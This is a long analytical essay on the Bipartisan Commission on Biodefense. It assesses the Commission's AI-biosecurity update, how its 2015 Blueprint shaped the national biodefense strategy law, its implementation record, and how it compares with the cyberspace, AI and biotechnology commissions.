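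The evidence on AI models themselves is weaker. The Commission writes about "uplift," the measurable increase in a person's ability to cause biological harm with an AI system's help. It states that in controlled trials, people with modest scientific training produced significantly stronger plans for acquiring biological weapons when they had access to a leading model. This is the most alarming claim in the update, but it has no citation, so a reader can't check who took part, which model they used or how anyone graded the plans. Even with a better plan, a person would still need materials and laboratory skill to make a working weapon. When the Commission later calls for repeatable uplift trials, it cites a question-and-answer test in virology. Such a test can measure what a model knows and provide a baseline, but not how much the model helps a person.

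Three of the ten sources in the notes are pages published by OpenAI. The Commission cites two of them, both about the company's model for biological research, to support the claim that such models are faster and cheaper than any earlier method. OpenAI had sent a witness to the meeting and had an obvious interest in the claim, so an independent comparison would have been more convincing. Nothing suggests that the company asked for the citations, and the Commission may have chosen the pages because they were recent and easy to find.

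The Commission also points out that no federal rule requires developers to assess biological risk before they release a model. The update recommends paying for facilities where tests could take place but does not ask for such a rule, so a developer could decline to use the facilities.

This is partly because of the format. The Apollo Program is a list of technologies for the government to fund, and a regulation would fit more naturally in a Blueprint. Spending on defense is also easier for both parties to support than a new duty on companies, and perhaps easier to agree on within a month. But even as a spending proposal, the update is vague. In the toxins report, published two months earlier, the Commission told Congress which laws to amend and which officials should act. The AI update has no budget or deadline, and it addresses its requests to the United States, governments at all levels,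 industry and international partners without saying who should act first.

At least one commissioner wanted to go further. In October, Panjabi (2026) argued in *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official* that voluntary safeguards were not enough and that the country needed clear triggers for action before a crisis. He was writing under his own name in *Fortune*. His argument doesn't contradict the update, but it suggests that the update was something all the commissioners could accept, rather than the most that any of them would have supported.

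### What the staff add

The Commission could move this fast partly because its staff already knew the subject. The update cites a 2020 article on the risks of combining AI with biotechnology, whose lead author, John T. O'Brien, appears to be the Commission's associate director. The Commission had also held meetings on the overlap between computing and biology in 2019 and 2021. Ten commissioners with other jobs would have had trouble keeping up with the research over those years, and a temporary commission would have had to hire someone and wait for them to learn the field.

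The staff also connect one report to the next. In the toxins report, they linked each of the eight recommendations to an earlier one in the 2015 or 2024 Blueprint, so a legislator who had supported the Blueprint could treat the new proposals as a way to carry it out. The commissioners change, and some joined after the Commission had settled most of its positions, but George has been there since the first report.

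That continuity depends on very few people. Bumb, the deputy director, was on the staff list in May 2025 but not a year later, and the Commission did not name another deputy. The remaining four produced the toxins report in May, organized the AI meeting in June and published the update in July. If George left, the Commission would lose its most frequent witness in Congress and the only director it has had since 2018.

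## What became of the recommendations

In 2015 the Study Panel concluded that the government could carry out all 33 of its recommendations within five years. Five years later, during a pandemic, the government had finished very little of the work, by the Commission's own count. The clearest success was a national biodefense strategy, which Congress ordered in 2016 and the White House released in September 2018. It is also the strongest evidence of the panel's influence.

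### From the Blueprint to the statute

The third recommendation in the 2015 Blueprint was a single strategy for all of biodefense. The panel listed ten presidential directives and nine laws as examples of existing policy and argued that nobody could enforce so many documents coherently. It wanted the vice president to direct the work, starting with an inventory of what these policies required and what each requirement cost. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) would check the finished strategy for gaps.

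The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, which had heard from Lieberman and Ridge the previous October, was the first to take up the idea, approving the National Biodefense Strategy Act on 25 May 2016. According to the Congressional Budget Office's cost estimate, *S. 2967, National Biodefense Strategy Act of 2016* (2016), the bill would have required the president to set up a Biodefense Coordination Council to develop the strategy. The president would also have had to report to Congress every 180 days until the strategy was ready, and update it at least every five years.

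In a statement the same day, the Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense (2016) quoted Lieberman praising the committee for requiring the administration to "harmonize a trove of directives and policies." The bill reached the Senate's calendar on 30 August (ProPublica, *National Biodefense Strategy Act of 2016*, 2016), but it never became law on its own.

The idea survived because the House had put similar language into its version of the National Defense Authorization Act, an annual bill on military policy that Congress nearly always passes. Open Philanthropy noted that the House text and the Senate bill both reflected two of the panel's three overarching recommendations, the coordination council and the strategy. Section 1086 of the final act required a strategy but not a council. President Obama signed the act on 23 December 2016, less than 14 months after the Blueprint came out.

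The table compares the Blueprint with section 1086, which now appears in the U.S. Code's *National biodefense strategy*.

| Subject | 2015 Blueprint | Section 1086 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who develops the strategy | The vice president directs it | The secretaries of defense, health, homeland security and agriculture, "jointly" |
| Existing policy | "collate all extant biodefense policies, laws, and treaties" | "inventory and assessment of all existing strategies, plans, policies, laws" and agreements between agencies |
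| GAO's task | "analyze gaps in resources mapped against the requirements of the National Biodefense Strategy" | "analyze gaps and resources mapped against the requirements of the National Biodefense Strategy" |
| Reports to Congress | A progress report every year | A briefing for four House committees every year, at first until 2019 |
| Later revisions | A major review every four years | A review every two years |
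| Coordination | A White House council led by the vice president | No council, but the strategy must recommend ways to improve coordination |

The instructions to GAO are the best evidence that the panel influenced the law. The statute's version differs from the panel's by one word, "and" in place of "in", which makes it harder to understand and is consistent with a slip in copying or editing. Congress also capitalized "National Biodefense Strategy" in this clause, as the panel had, but not elsewhere in the section. Whoever drafted the clause almost certainly had the Blueprint to hand, or another document that borrowed from it. The rest of the section is much less distinctive and could have come from anyone who wanted a strategy.

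The panel had wanted someone above the departments to settle their disagreements. Congress instead gave the job to four departments as equals, which defeated much of the panel's purpose.

### The strategy in practice

The law gave the four secretaries 275 days to produce the strategy, a deadline that fell in September 2017. The Trump administration released it about a year late. In a supporting memorandum, the White House told agencies to act consistently with both the strategy and section 1086, so the strategy was almost certainly a response to the law.

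The memorandum put the secretary of health and human services in charge of carrying out the strategy, and the secretary delegated this to the assistant secretary for preparedness and response, Robert Kadlec. Kadlec had been the Study Panel's founding staff director until early 2015, when he left for a senior staff job on the Senate intelligence committee. He was now running the effort the panel had asked for, although given his background he might well have pushed for a strategy even without the panel.

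His former colleagues were not satisfied with the result. In *Biodefense in Crisis*, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense said the strategy's execution had stalled. A steering committee brought the departments together, but it could not make them attend meetings or supply information. The first full assessment of federal biodefense programs and spending did not reach the White House until late 2020, too late to help with decisions about COVID-19. The Commission blamed the structure, arguing that "one federal department cannot tell other departments and agencies what to do." The Commission had hoped to avoid this problem by choosing the vice president.

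Congress later ordered an updated plan that would set out each department's role, how the departments would make decisions together, and what resources they would need. These are basic parts of a plan, so the order suggests that Congress also found the first one too vague.

Congress also acted on the panel's budget proposal, but more slowly. The fourth recommendation in 2015 was a unified biodefense budget, for which the White House budget office would collect figures from every agency each year. A law of 1 January 2021 requires that office to analyze all federal biodefense programs annually, beginning with fiscal year 2023, and to submit an integrated budget. The office must also give every agency the same definition of biodefense, which the panel had complained was missing. This law follows the Blueprint's wording less closely than the GAO clause does. The idea may have come from the panel,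 but Congress probably passed the law mainly because of the pandemic, which was in its first year and had many people asking where the money had gone.

### The count in 2021

The 2015 Blueprint divided its recommendations into 87 action items. In March 2021 the Commission published its count of what the government had done about them between 2015 and 2020.

| Status | Action items | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
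| Completed | 3 | 3% |
| Some action | 56 | 64% |
| No action | 22 | 25% |
| Emergency or crisis action in response to COVID-19 | 6 | 7% |

The government had taken some action on three-quarters of the items and finished one in 29. Supporters and critics could both accurately cite the count in their favor, because "some action" could mean anything from a pilot project to a nearly finished reform. The count also gives every item the same weight, so putting the vice president in charge of biodefense counts the same as limiting a hospital program's administrative costs.

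The Commission was grading the government's progress, so the figures don't show how much of that progress the Commission caused. An agency that was already improving its disease surveillance in 2015 would appear as "some action" even if nobody there had read the Blueprint. Nor does a recommendation that saw no action necessarily reflect failed advocacy, since the panel had planned to concentrate on only three to five of its recommendations after 2016.

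The Commission drew a much bolder conclusion from the count, writing that adopting its recommendations would have greatly helped the government and its partners prevent COVID-19 from becoming a pandemic. This is hard to believe, because the virus was spreading in other countries before American officials knew about it. Later in the same report, the Commission was more cautious about the national strategy, saying "we will never know" what difference carrying it out in full would have made.

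Ron Klain, one of the Commission's witnesses and formerly President Obama's Ebola coordinator, had predicted the crisis fairly well. At a public meeting in May 2017, he said that President Trump's advisers would probably have to tell him about a historic catastrophe abroad that might reach the United States, and that the most likely cause was an epidemic. Klain's warning doesn't seem to have changed much, and the Commission admitted that little had come of its own warnings.

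The Commission's first recommendation was to put the vice president in charge of biodefense. The Obama administration considered this but instead created a directorate for global health security and biodefense within the National Security Council (NSC). The Trump administration abolished the directorate, and the Biden administration restored it. By 2021 the Commission had accepted that having the vice president lead did not appeal to presidents. It proposed a deputy national security adviser for biodefense, with the vice president overseeing the work.

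The pandemic had also partly tested the original idea. In late February 2020, Trump put Vice President Mike Pence in charge of the White House coronavirus task force, and the Commission later described the federal response as often "disorganized and contradictory." The test wasn't fair, because Pence took over during an emergency, without the years of preparation or the control over budgets that the panel had recommended. But it does suggest that the vice president's rank isn't enough to make the departments work together.

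### The Apollo Program and the money

The Commission published the Apollo Program in January 2021, the month Biden took office. It proposed spending about $10 billion a year for ten years on fifteen technology priorities, including vaccines prepared in advance for whole families of viruses, drugs that work against many viruses, and quick tests people could use at home. Its stated aim was to end the era of pandemics by 2030.

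In September 2021 the White House announced a similar plan. It would have cost $65.3 billion over seven to ten years, or roughly $6.5 billion to $9 billion a year, with most of the money going to vaccines, treatments, tests and other technology. The White House said the effort should be managed like the Apollo program, with a single office acting as mission control.

The Commission may have influenced this plan, since Klain was by then Biden's chief of staff and the Commission's proposal had been public for almost eight months. But Klain had learned about epidemics by managing the response to one, and politicians have compared expensive projects to the moon landings since the 1960s. After the COVID-19 vaccines succeeded so quickly, almost any group of scientists asked to prepare for the next pandemic would have wanted to develop vaccines even faster. No sentence in either plan links them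 as closely as the GAO clause links the Blueprint to section 1086.

Congress funded very little of the plan. The administration hoped to get a first installment of at least $15 billion through Biden's large social spending bill. The House cut the amount before passing the bill in November 2021, and the Senate never passed it. The smaller law that replaced it in 2022, the Inflation Reduction Act, included no money for the plan. Biden asked for $88.2 billion over five years in his next budget, but Congress did not provide it. In December 2022, Congress created a White House Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy, which was much cheaper. Federal agencies continued to develop some of the technologies on the Commission's list with their ordinary budgets and leftover COVID-19 money, but many of those projects would have existed without the Apollo Program.

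The proposal also had a weakness that the Commission's own work exposed. Two months after publishing it, the Commission wrote that the American contribution to COVID-19 vaccines had exceeded the most optimistic expectations, but that the United States had done worse than similar countries in nearly every other part of its response. If so, the worst problems were in areas such as coordination, hospital supplies and clear public guidance, and a technology program would mostly help the part that had gone best. Better tests and masks would have helped in 2020, but states would still have been bidding against each other to buy them.

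Filippa Lentzos's criticism of Open Philanthropy's priorities could also apply to the Apollo Program, since in most years ordinary outbreaks of food poisoning or measles may do more harm than pandemics. The Commission could answer that one pandemic had just killed hundreds of thousands of Americans, and that many of the same tools would work against smaller outbreaks.

### Starting again in 2024

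The Atlantic Council describes the 36 recommendations in the 2024 Blueprint as building on the original 2015 report. The Commission repeated many of its earlier requests, including leadership from the White House, a budget that covers every agency, and better ways to detect germs in the air. The Blueprint has more than twice as many action items as the 2015 report, partly because of what the Commission had learned from COVID-19.

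A recommendation can succeed at first and still need repeating. A law may require a budget analysis that agencies then do badly, or a president may create an office that the next president closes. But many of the 2015 proposals were meant to prevent this cycle of building and neglect, and it continued.

About 30 people worked on biosecurity at the White House by the end of Biden's term, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats*, which summarizes an August 2026 *Washington Post* report. They coordinated federal agencies and advised senior officials on the science. After Trump returned to office in January 2025, his administration cut the team, and at times nobody at the White House worked only on biosecurity. The administration also closed the NSC's health security unit and the pandemic office that Congress had created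 in 2022, and broke up parts of the Department of Homeland Security and the intelligence director's office that dealt with biological threats.

The administration also weakened or delayed some policies. It revoked a 2023 executive order on artificial intelligence that had called for stronger biological safeguards, and it cast doubt on a 2024 policy that required sellers of genetic material to screen their customers. Trump called for a revised version of the screening policy by August 2025, but none had appeared a year later.

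Gerald Parker, one of the Commission's original ex officio members, took charge of biosecurity at the National Security Council early in 2025 but left that summer. His appointment did not prevent the cuts, but it shows that the Commission's people could still get senior jobs under a president who had little connection with its Republican commissioners.

A new Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo prompted the administration to reopen the pandemic office in the spring of 2026. In August, Politico reported that the White House was starting an initiative with its cybersecurity office and a senior health official. The Jerusalem Post reported that OpenAI had held several briefings on biological risks with the White House and half a dozen agencies. A White House official told *The Washington Post* that the administration had been developing policy for more than a year and was strengthening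 Biden-era rules it considered limited. Experts told the newspaper that reopening the office was not enough.

These events fit the pattern of improvised leadership that the Study Panel criticized in 2015. The panel's remedy was to make White House leadership permanent, but presidents can reorganize their own staff, and even an office created by law stood empty until an outbreak renewed the need for it. Congress's only practical way to apply pressure is to keep asking questions, but the annual briefings required by section 1086 ended on 1 March 2025, just as the cuts were taking place.

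Congress remained somewhat interested in biodefense, and a law of December 2025 included a provision on international biodefense capacity (U.S. Code, *Title 6, Domestic Security*). But the biggest requests changed little. An essay in The Republic of Agora (2026) observed that every administration since 1996 had published a plan for biological threats, and that none had fully carried out its plan or secured all the money for it from Congress. In September 2026 the Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* (2026) urged Trump to restore the White House's capacity and update the national strategies.

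### Influence or coincidence

When Open Philanthropy made its first grant in 2015, one of its questions was whether it could credit the panel with any change in policy, which it did not expect to answer with much confidence. A year later, it thought someone might have introduced a bill like the National Biodefense Strategy Act without the panel. It still thought it reasonable to credit the panel, because the bills reflected the panel's specific recommendations and not just its general concerns.

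This is a sensible test, and the wording of section 1086 passes it. However, the foundation was not a disinterested judge. It was explaining its decision to renew its support, and it relied on materials from the panel's staff, who also reviewed its account before publication. The panel was even less disinterested. After the law passed, one of its directors co-wrote an opinion article in The Hill, *Congress needs to act now to prevent another biodisaster like anthrax, Zika*, stating that the law implemented one of the panel's major recommendations.

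The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology was also discussing who should oversee a national biodefense strategy and hold agencies accountable for it in July 2016, according to its slides, published by the White House (2016). The council sent Obama its recommendations in November. In the Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense's *Incremental progress not enough to handle biological emergencies let alone catastrophic events*, Lieberman said that these recommendations were either the same as the panel's or consistent with them.

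Lieberman presented this as support for the panel, but it could also mean that informed people were reaching the same conclusion independently. The Senate committee approved its bill in May, before the council's July discussion and well before its letter, so the council's recommendations can't explain why the idea entered Congress, though they may have made the White House more willing to accept it.

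The dates are evidence against some of the panel's other claims. In its list of achievements up to spring 2016, the Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense included a decision by the president and Congress to double a fund for buying medical defenses against biological and other weapons in fiscal year 2016. Obama sent Congress his budget for that year in February 2015, almost nine months before the Blueprint came out. The panel could have influenced his part of the decision only through its first two meetings, which seems very unlikely. Congress settled the final amounts in December 2015, so the Blueprint could have influenced some of the votes, but the recent Ebola epidemic is a simpler explanation.

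The same list includes extra money for animal disease laboratories and for state and local health preparedness. The panel had recommended both, but so had the people who ran those programs, and Congress raises many budgets every year. Finding a legislator who changed position after reading the report or hearing from the commissioners would help show that the panel made a difference.

### The WMD Center's report

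A better comparison is with the Bipartisan WMD Terrorism Research Center, a similar group that accomplished less. Bob Graham and Jim Talent, the former senators who had led the WMD Commission, set up this nonprofit to continue the commission's work. In 2011 the center published a report card on the country's ability to respond to biological attacks, with many poor grades. When Open Philanthropy was considering the Study Panel, it thought this report had not led to much change in policy.

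Both projects were private, had well-known leaders from each party, and warned that the country was unprepared. Bipartisan leadership alone is therefore less likely to explain the panel's greater success with Congress.

Former Study Panel staff told the foundation that they expected to do better because they would present their report as advice, cooperate with the people they wanted to persuade, and propose better policies instead of concentrating on flaws in existing ones. A legislator can write a recommendation such as "GAO should review the strategy" into a bill, but can do little with a failing grade. The later history of section 1086 supports this explanation.

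However, the staff gave it before they had published anything, to a foundation they hoped would pay for their work. Other differences could matter as much. The Study Panel reported a year after Ebola reached the United States, had a Senate hearing on the day of publication, and received enough money afterward to keep lobbying. Two cases are too few to separate the effect of a report's tone from the effects of its timing and budget. The Commission itself published something close to a report card in 2021, but by then it had a list of unfinished proposals to go with the bad news.

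### How the record compares with other commissions

Jordan Tama, a political scientist at American University, has made the most useful study of when commissions change policy. *The Impact of National Security Commissions* (Tama 2011) presents a statistical analysis of all 51 commissions that reported on US national security between 1981 and 2006. *U.S. National Security Commissions, 1981-2009* (Tama 2013) extends the data to the end of the George W. Bush administration.

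The Study Panel would not have qualified for this sample even if it had started earlier. Tama's *Terrorism and National Security Reform* defines a commission as a temporary body created by Congress or the executive branch, with at least one private citizen as a member and a mandate to report within four years. Neither Congress nor the executive branch created the panel, and it became a standing body. Tama's findings are still the best available guide to what one might have expected from it.

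He measured success by whether the government adopted a commission's main recommendations, wholly or partly, within two years. As a second measure, he asked commissioners, their staff and government officials to rate a commission's impact from one to five, as part of 209 interviews. *Roundtable, Volume III, No. 16* (Holsti, Dahl and colleagues, 2012), a set of reviews with a reply by Tama, reports a median score of 2.95. The 9/11 Commission scored highest, at 4.61, and a 1992 commission on women in the armed forces scored lowest, at 1.33.

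The most important condition for success was a crisis. Tama distinguished crisis commissions, which the government creates after a disaster or scandal, from agenda commissions, which it creates in quieter times to promote a policy. *Recipe for Success* (2025), a guide for future commissions from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, reports that crisis commissions created by the executive branch had about half of their recommendations implemented on average, while commissions without a crisis generally had about 31 percent fully adopted. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress created without a crisis, was one exception and did considerably better.

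A narrow mandate also helped, because members could agree more easily and put all their effort into a few proposals. The Study Panel's mandate was very broad, ranging from foreign weapons programs to cattle disease. The panel was also closer to an agenda commission than a crisis commission, because the Ebola epidemic that had helped prompt it was no longer front-page news when it reported. Tama's findings on mandates and crises would therefore have led us to expect a modest result.

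The first three recommendations in the Blueprint were leadership by the vice president, a coordination council and a strategy. Only the strategy became law within two years. That rate is close to Tama's average of 31 percent for commissions without a crisis, but three recommendations are far too few for the match to mean much. The Commission counted 3 of 87 items as completed, a much lower rate, but its count covers every detail of the Blueprint, while Tama concentrated on main recommendations.

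The assessment also depends on whether success means getting a recommendation adopted or making it work. Tama chose adoption, because most commissions close before agencies carry out their ideas and can't influence that stage. Amy Zegart, who studied intelligence commissions in the 1990s, looked at implementation and found much less success, although Tama thinks this is partly because those commissions worked without a major crisis. The national biodefense strategy would be a clear success by Tama's standard but a doubtful one by Zegart's. Zegart's stricter standard seems fairer here, because the Commission stayed open to see its recommendations carried out.

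Tama's ratings also have weaknesses. In the roundtable, Loch Johnson, a scholar of intelligence, pointed out that they came from as few as two interviews per commission, with a median of six. A terrorism commission led by Paul Bremer scored 3.08 although the government had adopted none of its main recommendations in the following year and a half. An intelligence commission on which Johnson had worked scored only 2.78, though he believed it had brought about many quiet improvements. Tama replied that the officials he interviewed would have known about changes that outsiders couldn't see. The Study Panel may also have influenced agencies in ways that left no public record.

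Unanimity is the condition the Commission meets most easily. Tama argues that politicians take a unanimous report from a prestigious, politically mixed group as a sign that its proposals are sound and safe to support. This matters more than technical expertise, which is encouraging for a body made up mostly of former politicians. But more than two-thirds of the commissions he studied were unanimous, he wrote in *Three Cheers for Blue-Ribbon Panels* (The Wilson Quarterly, 2011), and many of them still failed. Members have little to gain from dissenting because they know a divided report will have less influence. Unanimity may be necessary for success, but it is too common to explain why some commissions succeed and others fail.

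Tama found that most commission recommendations had already come from someone else, and that a commission often helps by giving an old idea bipartisan backing. The science advisers' interest in a biodefense strategy therefore doesn't rule out an important role for the panel. Interviews would be the best way to settle the question. Tama used them to study a 2005 commission on weapons of mass destruction, speaking to officials in the agencies that its proposals would reorganize. Several told him that the changes had happened because of the report, including one whose agency had opposed them. Similar interviews with the congressional staff who drafted section 1086 could show whether they would have written it without the Blueprint.

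Lieberman knew from experience that a report could become useful long after publication. In January 2001, a commission led by Gary Hart and Warren Rudman proposed a homeland security agency, but few people paid attention. After the September 11 attacks, Lieberman called both men to testify before his committee and introduced a bill based on their idea, which led to the Department of Homeland Security. A standing body should be especially good at reviving its proposals in a crisis, because its staff can update them and its members are still available.

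COVID-19 gave the Commission that chance, and it got a budget law and a White House plan that Congress largely declined to fund. It may have gotten no more than that partly because the pandemic came to divide Americans. In his review of Tama's book, Glenn Hastedt argued that terrorist attacks had united Americans behind reform, while the Iraq War had divided them. The pandemic at first resembled the attacks in this respect, but soon became more like the war. By the time the Commission published its count in March 2021, the parties were fighting over masks, school closures and the powers of health officials, and many voters no longer agreed on what had gone wrong.

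## Other commissions built from the same parts

Since 2018 Congress has created three temporary commissions on cybersecurity, artificial intelligence and biotechnology, all subjects close to the Biodefense Commission's own. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, also runs a large group on health security. All four have well-known leaders and can claim, to some degree, to speak for both parties. They differ mainly in who chose the members, how long the work was meant to last, and whether any members could vote in Congress.

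### Who fills the seats

The Cyberspace Solarium Commission takes its name from a 1953 exercise in which President Eisenhower had teams of advisers argue for rival strategies toward the Soviet Union. Congress set it up in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019 to work out how the country should defend itself against serious cyberattacks. Four of its 14 seats went to serving officials, including the director of the FBI and the deputy secretary of defense, according to Federal Times' *The US cyberspace commission is taking shape … slowly*. They were ex officio members in the ordinary sense, unlike the Biodefense Commission's advisers. Congressional leaders chose the other ten. KNLV Radio reported that the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House picked three each and the minority leaders two each. Republicans controlled both chambers when the law passed, so they picked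 six and Democrats picked four.

Congressional leaders appointed both legislators and outsiders. Speaker Paul Ryan chose Representative Mike Gallagher and two cybersecurity experts (HSToday, *Ryan Makes Appointments to Cyberspace Solarium Commission*). Nancy Pelosi, the Democratic leader in the House, chose Representative Jim Langevin and former representative Patrick Murphy (MeriTalk, *Langevin, Murphy Added to Cyberspace Solarium Commission*). Gallagher became co-chair with Senator Angus King of Maine, an independent who sits with the Democrats, as Lieberman did. The fourth legislator was Ben Sasse, a Republican senator from Nebraska.

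The same act created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which had 15 members. HSToday reported that Congress appointed 12 of them, the secretary of defense two and the secretary of commerce one. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was the chair, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was the vice chair. Both had served under President Obama, Work as deputy secretary and Schmidt on the council of science advisers, so they didn't represent opposing parties. *Mignon Clyburn Named to Artificial Intelligence Commission*, in Multichannel News, repeated an early report that a sitting senator would join them, but the final list included no members of Congress.

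Congress planned the balance more carefully for the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), which began work in 2022. The law, reproduced in NSCEB's *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology* (2023), provides for 12 members. The chair and the senior minority member of each chamber's Armed Services Committee appoint two people each, one of whom must be a sitting legislator. The four party leaders in Congress appoint one each. Each party therefore chooses six members, including two sitting legislators, no matter who wins the next election.

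The heads of the two Armed Services Committees jointly pick its chair, and the senior minority members jointly pick the vice chair. This gives each party one post to fill only if one party controls both chambers. When the leaders were being chosen, Democrats held the Senate and Republicans held the House, so a Democrat and a Republican had to agree on each post. The committee heads first chose Jason Kelly, the chief executive of the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, as chair. He left to concentrate on his company, and Senator Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, replaced him, according to NSCEB's *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology Selects Senator Todd Young as Chair* (2024). The vice chair, Michelle Rozo, is a scientist, and the commission does not list her party.

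The CSIS Bipartisan Alliance for Global Health Security is the only other private body of the four. Its co-chairs are Richard Burr, a former Republican senator, and Julie Gerberding, who ran the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention under President George W. Bush. Neither has represented the Democrats, so the group's claim to be bipartisan depends on its other members. CSIS lists about 70 people, including three sitting members of Congress, the Democrats Ami Bera and Jon Ossoff and the Republican Buddy Carter. It also lists executives from Pfizer, Merck and GSK. A group that large probably works more as a network than as a commission, because 70 people can't easily question a witness or agree on the wording of a bill.

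| | Biodefense Commission | Cyberspace Solarium Commission | AI commission | Biotechnology commission | CSIS Alliance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who appoints | The Commission itself | Congressional leaders; four officials held seats by law | Congress (12), Defense (2), Commerce (1) | Party leaders and Armed Services leaders in Congress | Presumably CSIS |
| Chairs | A Democrat and a Republican | An independent who sits with Democrats, and a Republican | A technology executive, with a former Pentagon official as vice chair | A Republican senator, with a scientist as vice chair | A former Republican senator and a former Bush appointee |
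| Members | 10 | 14 | 15 | 11, with 12 seats in law | About 70 |
| Sitting legislators | None | Four | None | Four | At least three |
| Staff | 4 | Own staff; size uncertain | Own staff; size uncertain | Own staff and officials on loan; size uncertain | Three at an earlier CSIS commission |
| Money | Private, mostly from one foundation | Public; the Senate agreed to $4 million in 2018 | Public; $10 million at the start | Public; may not accept gifts of money | Private, through CSIS |
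| Lifespan | Since 2014 | 2019–2021, then CSC 2.0 | 2018–2021, then a private successor | 2022 to December 2026 | Since about 2023 |
| Recommendations adopted | 3 of 87 action items completed by 2020 | 29 of 82 by October 2025 | No comparable count | 25 in law, wholly or partly, by August 2026; the final report had 49 | No comparable count |

Staff size is the hardest of these to compare. For example, federal departments may lend officials to the biotechnology commission without charge, so its payroll wouldn't include everyone who works for it.

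Of the five commissions, the Biodefense Commission most clearly pairs its chairs by party. The Solarium and biotechnology commissions pair theirs more loosely, but appear to have had far more of their proposals enacted into law. When leaders of both parties appoint the members, each party has people on the commission whom it chose and trusts, so the chairs' party labels may matter less. Party leaders don't appoint the members of a private commission, so it has to show its balance through its choice of chairs.

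### Members who can vote

Sitting legislators helped the Solarium Commission before its first meeting. In August 2018 the Senate agreed to an amendment from Sasse providing $4 million for the commission, according to Bill Sponsor, a site that tracks legislation. The Study Panel, at about the same stage, was inviting guests to a fundraising breakfast.

They helped much more after the commission published its main report in March 2020. A central proposal was a Senate-confirmed national cyber director in the White House to coordinate the departments. Langevin introduced a House bill to create the post that June, with Gallagher's support, and Congress included it in the next defense authorization act. King, Gallagher and Langevin all sat on the Armed Services Committees, which write that act every year. The Biodefense Commission had asked for something similar in 2015, but Congress only required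 a strategy and didn't put anyone in charge of it.

The biotechnology commission has openly used the same method. NSCEB's *Biotech Amendments in the FY27 NDAA Process* matches amendments to the fiscal year 2027 defense bill with the commission's numbered recommendations. Representative Stephanie Bice, a Republican commissioner, submitted an amendment that would create a national biotechnology initiative with a coordination office, and Ro Khanna, a Democratic commissioner, co-sponsored it. Both had signed the commission's report, so no congressional aide had to discover the report, believe it and find a sponsor.

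Congress enacted several of the commission's May 2024 proposals that December, according to NSCEB's *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology Announces FY25 NDAA Biotechnology Provisions* (2024). The commission's final report came out four months later. In summer 2025, Breaking Defense's *Biotech boosters win big in both HASC, SASC defense policy bills* (2025) reported that many of the final recommendations were in both the House and Senate versions of the next defense bill.

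Legislators who sit on the commission can also support it in Congress. In October 2024 Khanna, then a member, introduced the *BioTech Innovation and National Security Continuation Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2024) to modify the commission. Under the original law, the commission would have closed in October 2026, 18 months after its final report. Its authority now runs until the end of December, so Congress must have extended it by two or three months.

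The Biodefense Commission does the opposite. The Study Panel lost Shalala as a commissioner when she was elected to the House and gained a vote there. No general rule stops a private group from including sitting members of Congress. Before the Alliance, CSIS ran a commission on health security whose members included three Democratic and three Republican legislators, according to CSIS's *Commission Members*. Two of them were Todd Young and Senator Patty Murray. Murray and Burr, who now co-chairs the Alliance, wrote the 2022 law that created the White House pandemic office. CSIS had argued for stronger White House leadership on health security, but so had many others, including the Biodefense Commission. Murray and Burr also led the Senate's health committee during a pandemic, so they had ample reason to take up the subject without CSIS.

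Having members of Congress on a commission hasn't been enough to win its hardest requests. The Solarium Commission asked each chamber to create a single select committee on cybersecurity, which would have taken authority from existing committees. Five years later, Ma's *2025 Annual Report on Implementation* (2025) found that Congress had "no appetite" for it. Ridge and Lieberman made the same kind of request, also without success. The biotechnology commission's proposed coordination office was included in a bill in April 2025, and Bice was still trying to attach it to another bill in 2026. Congressional Research Service's *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology* (2025) lists that office first among its examples of what the commission wanted, along with at least $15 billion over five years.

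### How the counts compare

CSC 2.0, the private project that continues the Solarium Commission's work, publishes a count of the commission's recommendations every year. Its record is the longest of any body in the table. The numbers below cover the 82 recommendations in the March 2020 report. I converted only the percentages, into whole numbers of recommendations.

| Year | Implemented | Nearing implementation | Less advanced |
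| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | 18 (22%) | 11 | 53 |
| 2022 | 25 (30%) | 23 | 34 |
| 2023 | 33 (40%) | 23 | 26 |
| 2024 | 39 (48%) | 26 | 17 |
| 2025 | 29 (35%) | 28 | 25 |

The real gap between the Solarium and Biodefense Commissions is probably much smaller than 35 percent against 3 percent, because the two bodies graded differently. The Biodefense Commission's figure is 3 completed items out of 87, also counted about five years after its report. CSC 2.0 calls a recommendation implemented if Congress has passed a law containing it, the president has issued an executive order, or someone has taken "other definitive action." The Biodefense Commission had a separate category for "some action," which held 56 of its items. Adding those to the completed items brings its figure to 68 percent, while adding the Solarium recommendations that were nearing implementation brings the 2025 figure to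 70 percent. The standards still aren't the same, since "some action" can mean less than "nearing implementation."

The biotechnology commission's count is even more generous. In its September newsletter, NSCEB (2026) reported that 25 of its recommendations had become law "either in full or in part" by 1 August. If the count leaves out earlier proposals, that is about half of the 49 recommendations in the final report, only 16 months after publication. But a law that orders a study of a problem could count as enacting part of a recommendation to solve it. NSCEB (2026) also counted the provisions signed into law, and that total grew slowly in 2026, from 21 by 1 January to 26 by August.

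All three bodies were assessing the response to their own advice, and even careful assessments can contain mistakes. Ma writes that more than three-quarters of the Solarium Commission's 116 recommendations, including those in later papers, are implemented or nearly so, but the chart on the same page shows 79, or 68 percent.

### After the mandate runs out

The number of Solarium recommendations counted as implemented fell from 39 to 29. The *2024 Annual Report on Implementation* (Ma and Montgomery, 2024) had found about 80 percent of the original recommendations implemented or close to it. A year later, the Trump administration had proposed cutting the budget of the government's main cyber defense agency by nearly 17 percent, and the director of national intelligence had announced the closure of a center that combined intelligence on cyber threats. The commission had recommended strengthening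 both. A commission that closed after its report would have claimed these recommendations as successes and never recorded the reversals.

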